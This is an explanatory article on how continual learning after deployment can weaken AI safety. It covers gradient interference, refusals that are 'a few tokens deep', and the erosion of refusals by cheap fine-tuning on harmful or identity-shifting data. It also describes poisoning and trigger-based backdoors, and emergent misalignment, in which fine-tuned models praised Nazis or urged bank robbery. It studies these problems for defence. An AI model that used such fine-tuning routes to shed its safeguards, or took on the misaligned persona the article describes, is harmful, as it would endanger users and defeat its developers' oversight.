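# Continual learning and safety constraints: how updates after deployment can weaken them and open new attacks

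## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning?

In continual learning, a deployed AI system is updated in ways that persist and affect its later behaviour. Most AI products do not learn this way. A developer trains, tests and releases a model, which then stays the same until the developer ships a new version. Many researchers want systems that keep learning after release, because such systems would stay current and stop repeating their mistakes. However, a system that keeps learning may lose safety behaviours it was trained to have before release, such as refusing to help with weapons. Whoever supplies the material it learns from also gains some influence over how it behaves later.

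Developers usually train an AI model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then deploy it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this sequence with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer freezes the weights, evaluators check whether CodeBot will write malware on request, and the company releases it. For months, programmers use the same model that the evaluators tested. Meanwhile, the developer collects feedback, trains and evaluates a second version, and replaces the first with it.

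Suppose instead that CodeBot learns while people use it. A programmer accepts one suggestion, rejects another and corrects a third, and each reaction shifts CodeBot's weights a little. A change made during use, from the data that use produces, is called an online update. After six months, CodeBot can handle libraries that came out after its original training, and it follows the team's conventions. It also differs from the system that the evaluators tested, so their results have become a less reliable guide to its behavior. This accumulated difference is called drift, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, if users who push back against a refusal are usually honest security professionals, a system that learns from user satisfaction will come to refuse less.

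Writers disagree about how much the term "continual learning" covers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves it for changes to the weights and treats memory features as a kind of lookup, because a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) treats it as another name for test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the input it is currently handling. A broader definition also covers notes that an assistant writes in one session and acts on in another. This definition is more useful for safety, because such notes can change what a system does even though its weights stay fixed.

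### The parts that can change

A deployed assistant consists of a model and a lot of ordinary software around it. Persistent updates can change any of the parts below.

| Part | What it is | An example of an update to CodeBot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set in training | A week of user corrections shifts the model's own numbers |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights, trained while the main model stays fixed | Each customer gets a small add-on trained on its own code |
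| Context | The text the model is working from: instructions, conversation, documents | A correction from ten minutes ago shapes the next suggestion |
| Memory bank | Stored notes or records that the system writes, retrieves and acts on in later sessions | CodeBot records which testing library the team prefers |
| Tools | Programs the model can call | CodeBot writes a script that runs the tests, and keeps it |
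| Surrounding program | The code that calls the model and decides which steps run when | A new rule sends every change through a second review |

Most adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it needs only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

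Learning from context is a borderline case of continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the context capacity of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at about 25 novels. But what a model learns from its context normally disappears when the session ends, unless something saves it to a memory bank or trains it into the weights.

The choice of which part of the system to update matters less than three properties of the updates, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sets out. An update process is bounded if it can change the system only by a limited amount from the version that evaluators tested. Daily training of the weights with no limit on the total change is unbounded, and after a year the tested version may be a poor guide to the current one. Updates are readable if a person or a monitoring program can see what the system has learned. Notes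 in plain language are usually readable and weight changes usually are not, although researchers can sometimes interpret weights. Updates may also be individual, so that one programmer's corrections affect only that programmer's CodeBot, or shared, so that they affect everyone's. When several coding agents work from the same instruction file, they already share updates on a small scale.

All three are matters of degree, and they combine. A developer who finds a bad entry in one customer's text memory can read it and delete it, and other customers are never affected by it. If the same fault enters shared weights through thousands of small updates, the developer may not find it, and restoring an earlier copy of the weights discards everything useful the system has learned since.

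### How an update can erase what came before

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of data. The procedure measures the model's error on the new examples, called the loss, and moves each weight a short step in the direction that reduces it:

w_new = w_old − η × ∇L_new(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, η for the step size, and ∇L_new for the slope of the loss on the new examples. The formula does not include the old examples, so when a weight serves both an old skill and a new one, the step improves the new skill regardless of its effect on the old one.

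Learning from human feedback changes the same weights using a different signal. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. Developers use RLHF to make a model helpful and to make it refuse some requests. They do this in large batches before release, and telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, according to Transformer. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan describes this stage as too large and expensive to repeat after every update.

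Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a neural network trains on new data. It is a common problem in industry. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration required updating the prediction models, which still had to work for the older configurations in production. Methods designed for continual learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with baselines that included plain fine-tuning.

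It is less clear how serious forgetting is for large language models. Transformer describes it as just as inevitable in them as in the toy networks where researchers first saw it over 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. Chan considers it a smaller problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity, so new learning interferes less with old; adapters leave the main weights unchanged; and developers can use replay, mixing stored older examples into new training. The two sources disagree less about repeated updates, since Chan also counts adapters among the fixes that work for a single step but do not accumulate.

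Problems appear over long runs of updates. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) talked to three people who train models, including Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a model-training platform. According to Zhang's account of the conversation in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill said that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, causes catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. He said the same of on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own output. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves general abilities better but adds little new knowledge. This is a practitioner's report, not a published measurement, but it is consistent with the formula.

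O'Neill was describing a case of the stability–plasticity trade-off. Yildirim, Gok Yildirim and Vanschoren, in *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training*, write that too much plasticity leads to forgetting and too much stability prevents adaptation. The trade-off is awkward for developers who want a safe system, because they want a few behaviours to stay fixed and nearly everything else to adapt, and the ordinary fine-tuning objective has no term for that preference.

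### Where safety constraints live

A safety constraint is a behaviour the developer wants the system to keep no matter what else it learns, such as CodeBot's refusal to write malware. More broadly, developers train the model to have a stable character and values. Researchers sometimes call this the model's identity, without implying that the model is conscious.

Much of a model's safety behavior is stored in its weights. RLHF and similar training store refusals in the same weights that later updates change, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that no barrier separates the weights that matter for safety from those that matter for capability. This argument from how training works establishes that later learning could damage a refusal, but not how often it does or how much training it takes.

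Other protections are outside the model. A filter, often a small classifier, screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. Permissions limit which files, accounts and networks CodeBot can reach. A company may require a person to approve new code before it goes live, or install an update gate, a check that a proposed update must pass before it takes effect. Further training of the model doesn't remove any of these protections. Chan lists classifiers that run during use among the methods that might still work on a changing model, but she expects they won't be enough alone and notes that nobody has yet applied them to continual learning. If the system can rewrite its own tools or surrounding program, it can also change the outer protections, unless the developer prevents it from accessing them.

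Attackers can exploit both layers. Data poisoning means supplying training data chosen to make the trained system misbehave. For example, a hostile group could send CodeBot false corrections until it learns to leave out a security check. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, CodeBot might write sound code except in projects that mention one company's name. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that harmful data can be harder to detect when a system learns from use. Providers of today's fine-tuning services can scan a customer's whole dataset at once, but a system that learns from use might receive the same material one item at a time, and each item could look innocent.

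Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge finds the model fulfilled. A stricter figure, ASR@10, counts a request if any of ten attempts succeeds. The two can differ widely, so an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per request. For example, a model with a 12 percent chance of complying on each attempt would comply at least once in ten independent attempts about 72 percent of the time.

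### What learns from use in December 2026

General-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, still have frozen weights, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use, and no developer is known to have announced one since. The newest models arrived as new versions in the usual way, including OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #196* in late November 2026. Some uncertainty remains because companies disclose little about how often they replace a model without changing its name.

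These products do have memory. When Claude appears to remember a user, it is retrieving chat information stored in a separate database, not in its weights. Some narrower products learn from use by updating their models' weights. The clearest example comes from the coding-assistant company Cursor, which updates its Tab model several times a day and tests new versions of its Composer model every five hours.

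In the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, went further, and Transformer quotes his prediction that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei's remark is too vague to judge as a prediction. With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true in the sense most people would give it, which would be a general-purpose product whose weights keep improving from use. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* recounts an April 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, still named continuous learning among the unsolved problems.

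A defender of the prediction could answer that we should not look for continual learning in a model's weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Better memory and longer contexts let assistants use what they learned in one job in the next. On that view, 2026 brought real progress. Whether it was "satisfying" depends on how much a model can learn from notes alone.

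Research on updating the weights themselves has advanced. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) observe that existing models cannot transfer what they learn in context to their long-term weights. Their solution, which Google Research (2026) presented on its blog on 27 October as the "sleep framework", alternates between two phases. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves selected information into slower-changing weights, and then trains on examples it has generated itself. In one test, the model learned new languages one after another with almost no loss on the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made it forget them. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* cautions that the experiments used open models with 1.7 and 8 billion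 weights, and that the new facts came from documents, not users' conversations. It adds that nobody outside the team has replicated the results and that Google has announced no plan to deploy the method.

In a preprint of 16 November, researchers at six American universities had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights directly, without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, while three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so the model did not do the hard part of continual learning, which is building on earlier gains.

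Some researchers think the remaining obstacle will be overcome soon. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has co-founded a company to build continually learning agents, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though the cure he means is based on his own method. According to Zhang, the three guests on Patel's podcast expected more gradual progress, with the time between model releases shrinking from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, and they would call the problem solved only at that point.

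## Why can harmless new training weaken safety?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer requests that it used to refuse. CodeBot might train on a thousand correct answers about spreadsheets and then write malware on request. Researchers have reproduced this effect in several model families since 2023. The fine-tuning formula partly explains it.

### How a step on new data changes the safety loss

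Two gradients matter here. The first is ∇L_new from that formula, or g_new for short. The second, g_safe, is the slope of the safety loss, which is high when the model gives harmful answers where its developer wants refusals. If a fine-tuning step of −η × g_new is small, the safety loss changes by roughly the movement times its own slope:

change in L_safe ≈ −η (g_safe · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. A step that improves the new task also improves safety if the dot product is positive, and makes safety worse if it is negative. Researchers call the negative case gradient interference.

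If a model has only two weights, with g_safe = (1, 2), g_new = (3, −2) and η = 0.1, the dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = −1, so the safety loss rises by about 0.1. The step lowers the first weight by 0.3, which reduces the safety loss by 0.3, and raises the second by 0.2, which increases it by 0.4. Harmless new examples can cause this if they call for a higher second weight while refusals depend on a lower one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting, and its tests include a method that corrects an update whenever this dot product is negative.

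In a large model, we might expect the dot product to be close to zero for unrelated tasks. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates the overlap expected by chance. If refusals depend on ten of the 8 billion possible directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update would put only about a billionth of its squared length into those ten. By this reasoning, training on spreadsheets should leave refusals almost unchanged.

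This reassurance fails because the estimate holds only for one small step from one starting point, and slopes change as the weights move. If the safety loss in the example curves upwards with strength 10 in each direction, the same step raises it by 0.75 rather than the estimated 0.1. Curvature matters even more for a well-trained model, which is near a minimum of its safety loss. Because g_safe is almost zero there, the first-order estimate predicts almost no damage from any new data, and nearly all the damage comes from the terms it leaves out.

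The new task's gradient also changes direction during training. Suppose the new task uses a weight *a*, and refusals are sensitive to another weight *b*. At first, the new examples may push only on *a*. But if the best value of *b* for the new task depends on *a*, moving *a* creates a push on *b*. This push grows in proportion to training time t, so *b* drifts by an amount proportional to t². Near its minimum, the safety loss rises with the square of the drift, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply that increase by 16.

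Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but only for early training. Their proof assumes that the model starts at an optimum for safety and that the new task's curvature bends the path towards sensitive directions. Measuring this bending in a real model takes too much computation, so their experiments did not test the fourth-power law itself. The result still shows how a developer could check the gradients before training, find no conflict, and have the model lose its refusals later.

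### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

The standard reference for this effect is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on their own computers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

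The experiments used three kinds of data. The harmful examples paired dangerous requests with compliant answers. The identity-shifting examples contained nothing dangerous but trained the model to present itself as an assistant that puts obedience first. The benign data came from public datasets that many developers use. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds images.

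| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 pass | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

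Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and none of the moderation tools tested flagged the identity-shifting data. Mixing refusal examples into the training data helped, but never returned a model to its original level of safety. Ten refusal examples cut the GPT-3.5 identity-shifting result from 87.3 to 13.0 percent, while a thousand cut the Alpaca result only from 31.8 to 22.1 percent.

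Harmless data weakened safety much less than harmful data did, and the size of the effect depended on the training settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama-2 less safe. Qi and colleagues suggested that the cause might be catastrophic forgetting or a tension between being helpful and being harmless.

Later work repeated the benign experiment on newer models, though not on the largest ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent on Llama and from 7.3 to 63.6 percent on Qwen. Training the models on 10,000 additional refusal examples beforehand reduced their initial ASR to zero, but the same 100 harmless examples still raised it to 59.6 percent on Llama and 67.5 percent on Qwen.

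These figures are far higher than those from 2023, but the training was also harsher, so they don't show that newer models are more fragile. Guo and colleagues went through the data five times, using much smaller batches than the 2023 benign runs on Llama-2 and steps two and a half times as large. This damaged Llama in other ways too. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after training on 100 examples and to 28.0 percent after 5,000, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

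By contrast, when the team used a gentler method, training a LoRA adapter on the 100 examples, the ASR fell slightly, to 2.4 percent on Llama and 4.5 percent on Qwen. After 5,000 examples it was 44.8 percent on Llama but only 9.1 percent on Qwen. So an adapter can delay the damage, but how long depends on the model.

Springer and colleagues found similar differences between smaller models. They fully fine-tuned two of them on 100 randomly chosen school maths problems and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. The same maths problems can be nearly harmless for one model and damaging for another, so a developer cannot judge a dataset by its contents alone.

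Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few conflicting examples caused the collapse. They ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful data, then trained Llama on the 100 that resembled it least. The ASR was still 53 to 55 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. A second ranking method gave 62 to 71 percent, and in one of its three comparisons the examples ranked as safer weakened safety more than random ones did. Choosing examples that conflict less at the start of training therefore helps somewhat but does not prevent the collapse, as we would expect if gradients change during training.

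### Are refusals only a few tokens deep?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of apology or refusal. After such an opening, the model continues harmlessly because it follows ordinary language patterns.

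The researchers first tested models that had never had safety training. The original Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the test requests. When the researchers started each answer with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. So training can make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

The researchers then checked whether real safety training takes this shortcut. They fed harmful answers to a safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training, and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each position. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. When the researchers made safety-trained models continue from the start of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent as that start grew longer.

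The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers rarely write one that begins to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it starts nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, it gets almost no training on what to do when a harmful answer is already under way.

Fine-tuning quickly undoes such a shallow change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its predictions changed most at the first tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. They also found that these attacks were less effective when they limited how much the predictions for the first tokens could change during fine-tuning. This is better evidence that changes at the first tokens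 weaken safety than the measurements alone.

Later papers dispute how general the finding is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard preference-training method with one that presents the training examples in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at each position in an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 on the paper's scale with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. How far into an answer the suppression extends therefore depends on how developers train refusals. Even the standard method had some effect well past the opening, so "a few tokens deep" describes only where most of the change lies.

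*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides evidence that a model carries information about harm deep into an answer, even when this doesn't stop it from continuing. The method inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and examines the model's internal activity at those markers. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the further the answer had gone, which challenges a stronger reading of the claim, that nothing in the model registers harm once an answer is under way.

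### Which examples do the most damage?

If some harmless examples weaken safety more than others, a developer could leave out the worst ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026). They measured the length of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example changes the weights, regardless of direction. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with medium gradients, or a random selection.

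Training on examples with large gradients weakened safety the most. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1 percent to 18.4 percent after training on these examples, compared with 12.7 percent for random examples and 5.8 percent for those with medium gradients. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 3.2 percent to 15.1 percent with large-gradient examples, 9.8 percent with random ones and 4.9 percent with medium-gradient ones.

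The damaging examples had short answers and were not about dangerous subjects. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group, 54.6 in the medium group and 201.7 in the small-gradient group. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions about a supplied text. Chat models tend to give long answers, so a one-word target produces a large error and a large update to the weights.

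Bach and colleagues think these examples pull a model back towards its state before safety training, and the model's predictions did move in that direction. The 2024 finding suggests another possible explanation, which they did not test. An 11-token answer is nearly all opening tokens, so training on it mostly changes how the model begins its answers, which is where refusals are easiest to weaken.

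Their method applies the finding during training. For each batch, it drops examples whose loss is unusually high or low, measures the gradients of the rest, and trains on those closest to the median, about a fifth of the batch. In the main experiment, they trained adapters on four tasks in sequence: Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The figures below are ASRs averaged over the four stages.

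| Examples used for training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Small gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Part of the benefit came from training on less data, since selecting examples at random produced nearly half of the improvement on Llama and about a fifth on Qwen2.5. With medium-gradient examples, average task scores rose by 1.8 points on Qwen2.5 and 3.9 on Qwen3, and were almost unchanged on Llama. Training on small-gradient examples was safer still, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with medium-gradient ones.

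On HarmBench, a test with more varied attacks, the method cut Llama's attack success rate from 27.8 to 5.0 percent. Shrinking large gradients while keeping the examples helped much less, cutting Qwen2.5's rate only from 36.7 to 31.2 percent. Bach and colleagues conclude that the examples cause the problem, not the size of their gradients. However, AdamW, the training algorithm they used, already rescales gradients to a large extent, which weakens the comparison.

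They also compared their method with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older technique that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier training. They describe EWC as making safety worse on Llama, but in their main results it lowered the ASR slightly, from 44.2 to 40.2 percent. On HarmBench, EWC did worse than ordinary training, at 31.0 percent.

The results varied a lot between stages and depended heavily on the order of the tasks. When the medical questions came before the maths, Llama's ASR was 1.0 percent with medium gradients and 7.8 percent with random selection, compared with 18.3 and 31.9 percent in the original order. A system that learns from users has no control over the order in which material arrives, so results from one fixed sequence may not carry over to it. Selecting by gradient also made training take 1.5 times as long, and the largest model in the study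 had 8 billion weights.

### Forgetting or shallow training?

There are two main explanations for why refusals disappear. One is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the parts of the model that detect a harmful request and connect it with a refusal. The other is that the model still detects harm, but safety training built only a weak connection between that detection and the first words of the answer, so a small update can disrupt it.

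If an update weakens only the connection and leaves the underlying ability intact, the developer could repair the connection with little effort after each update, although the system might be unsafe until then. If the ability itself is gone, the developer has to protect it during every update or retrain it.

Forgetting should damage other abilities as well as safety, while shallow safety training should make refusals fail first, so measuring other abilities helps tell the two explanations apart. Guo and colleagues' Qwen2.5 results fit the second explanation: after 100 examples, the attack success rate rose by 56 points while MMLU fell by less than 5. Llama fits less well because it lost almost 14 points on MMLU. At 5,000 examples, both models lost much more general knowledge under full fine-tuning, and the researchers suggest that forgetting plays a part at that scale.

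The sample-selection study also suggests that safety loss and forgetting of earlier tasks can occur separately, although Bach and colleagues argue that the same large-gradient examples cause both. Their method reduced both on Qwen3, but on Qwen2.5 and Llama it cut the ASR by more than half without reducing forgetting.

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that detection survives. Guo and colleagues measured at each layer how strongly Llama favoured refusal words over compliance words. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the layers, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusal. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so copying it would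 transfer almost any difference between two models.

The most striking evidence that safety training is shallow is how easily safety can be restored. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology, without changing the weights, also lowered the rate. It fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent on the Llama model that had received 10,000 extra refusal examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent on one that had received 256.

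However, the apology test cannot show that safety training survived, because in the 2024 experiments the same trick also worked on models without safety training. The ten-example result is also inconclusive because it lacks a comparison with a model that never learned to refuse. If ten examples would also make that model refuse, quick recovery is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model retained its safety training. Researchers would also need to check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

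A more direct test would fine-tune two versions of one model on the same harmless data. One version would have had ordinary refusal training, and the other refusal training that extends deep into the answer. The second version should keep its refusals for longer if shallowness is the main problem, but both should lose them at about the same rate if forgetting is. Until someone runs these comparisons, the evidence favours shallow training as the main cause of early failures, with forgetting adding to the damage as updates accumulate.

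## Can new learning change a system's values or identity?

New training can change a model's character as well as remove its refusals. In some experiments, the changed model made harmful suggestions to people who had asked for nothing harmful. If an update only weakens CodeBot's refusals, CodeBot will write malware for users who request it and serve everyone else as before. A change in character also puts ordinary users at risk, because CodeBot might leave a security hole in an honest programmer's website or recommend fraud to someone who asks how to earn money.

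A model can lack refusals and still have a mostly decent character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. They called an answer misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. This version scored 7 percent for misalignment because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general ill will. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made the normal GPT-4o, so in this experiment refusal training did not protect a model's character from bad data.

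### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways, a change they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer containing insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

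*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model's apparent intentions made the difference, since an assistant can help a teacher without bad intentions.

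The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions, but the researchers had picked those questions after seeing interesting answers to them. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and this lower figure is the fairer estimate.

Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model told a user to rob a bank when they needed money.

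The team also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. This time the training included no examples of bad answers, only a score that was higher when the model's own answers were wrong. The model still became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. This matters for systems that learn from use, because user feedback also tends to reach a model as a score.

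Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 sentences and compared the version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, to control for the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. For a sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but hunting the friend down with a gun after training on insecure code.

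GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), did so in both training runs. Three more became misaligned in one run. Larger models were more susceptible overall, and the researchers suggest that consistent misalignment needs more than about 200 billion weights. That threshold probably applies only to training on insecure code. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers 40 percent of the time from models with as few as 14 billion weights.

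Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned the task before their character changed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant sign of misalignment. In all seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it. Five of them kept at least 90 percent of the skill, and the other two kept 75 and 87 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by trying different learning schedules for one narrow task, but found no strong run that kept a better character at a similar or lower training loss. Both results can hold because the training loss can keep falling after a model has nearly mastered a skill.

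Early stopping suits a developer who trains a model once and then releases it, but a system that learns from use has no last training step. If CodeBot were trained on the same kind of bad example every day for months, its developer would have to notice that it had already learned what those examples teach and stop training on them.

### Measuring character inside a model

Testers can miss a change in a model's character if they ask the wrong questions, so researchers also look for it inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many traits correspond to a direction in that space, and moving the activations in that direction makes the trait stronger.

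Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions in 2025 and named them persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to training methods, explains the procedure. It starts from a description of a trait in plain language, such as "dishonest". The model produces one group of answers that show the trait and another group that don't, and the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

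v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

If CodeBot had only two activations, averaging (4, 1) for dishonest answers and (1, 1) for honest ones, the vector for dishonesty would be the difference, (3, 0). Only the first number would track dishonesty. A developer could ask CodeBot the same questions before and after an update. If the first number rose from 1.2 to 2.8 on average, CodeBot would have moved towards dishonesty, perhaps before it told a noticeable lie. The developer could also suppress the trait without retraining by subtracting some of the vector from the activations while CodeBot runs, a technique called steering.

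Chen and colleagues reported that changes in a trait after fine-tuning closely followed movement along its persona vector. Wang and colleagues found a similar relationship using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad data. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

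Activity in this feature rose more in every misaligned model they compared than in any aligned one. The rise also gave an early warning: when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the feature was clearly more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the standard test.

The feature also suggests why training on insecure code would change a model's whole character. Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Bad code and bad advice are more likely to come from a malicious character, so strengthening that character reduces the training loss on thousands of such examples at once. It also brings out the character's other habits. The retrained o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was taking on a "bad boy persona", which supports this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues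 report that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning partly predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards, so some of the pattern comes from what the model had learned earlier.

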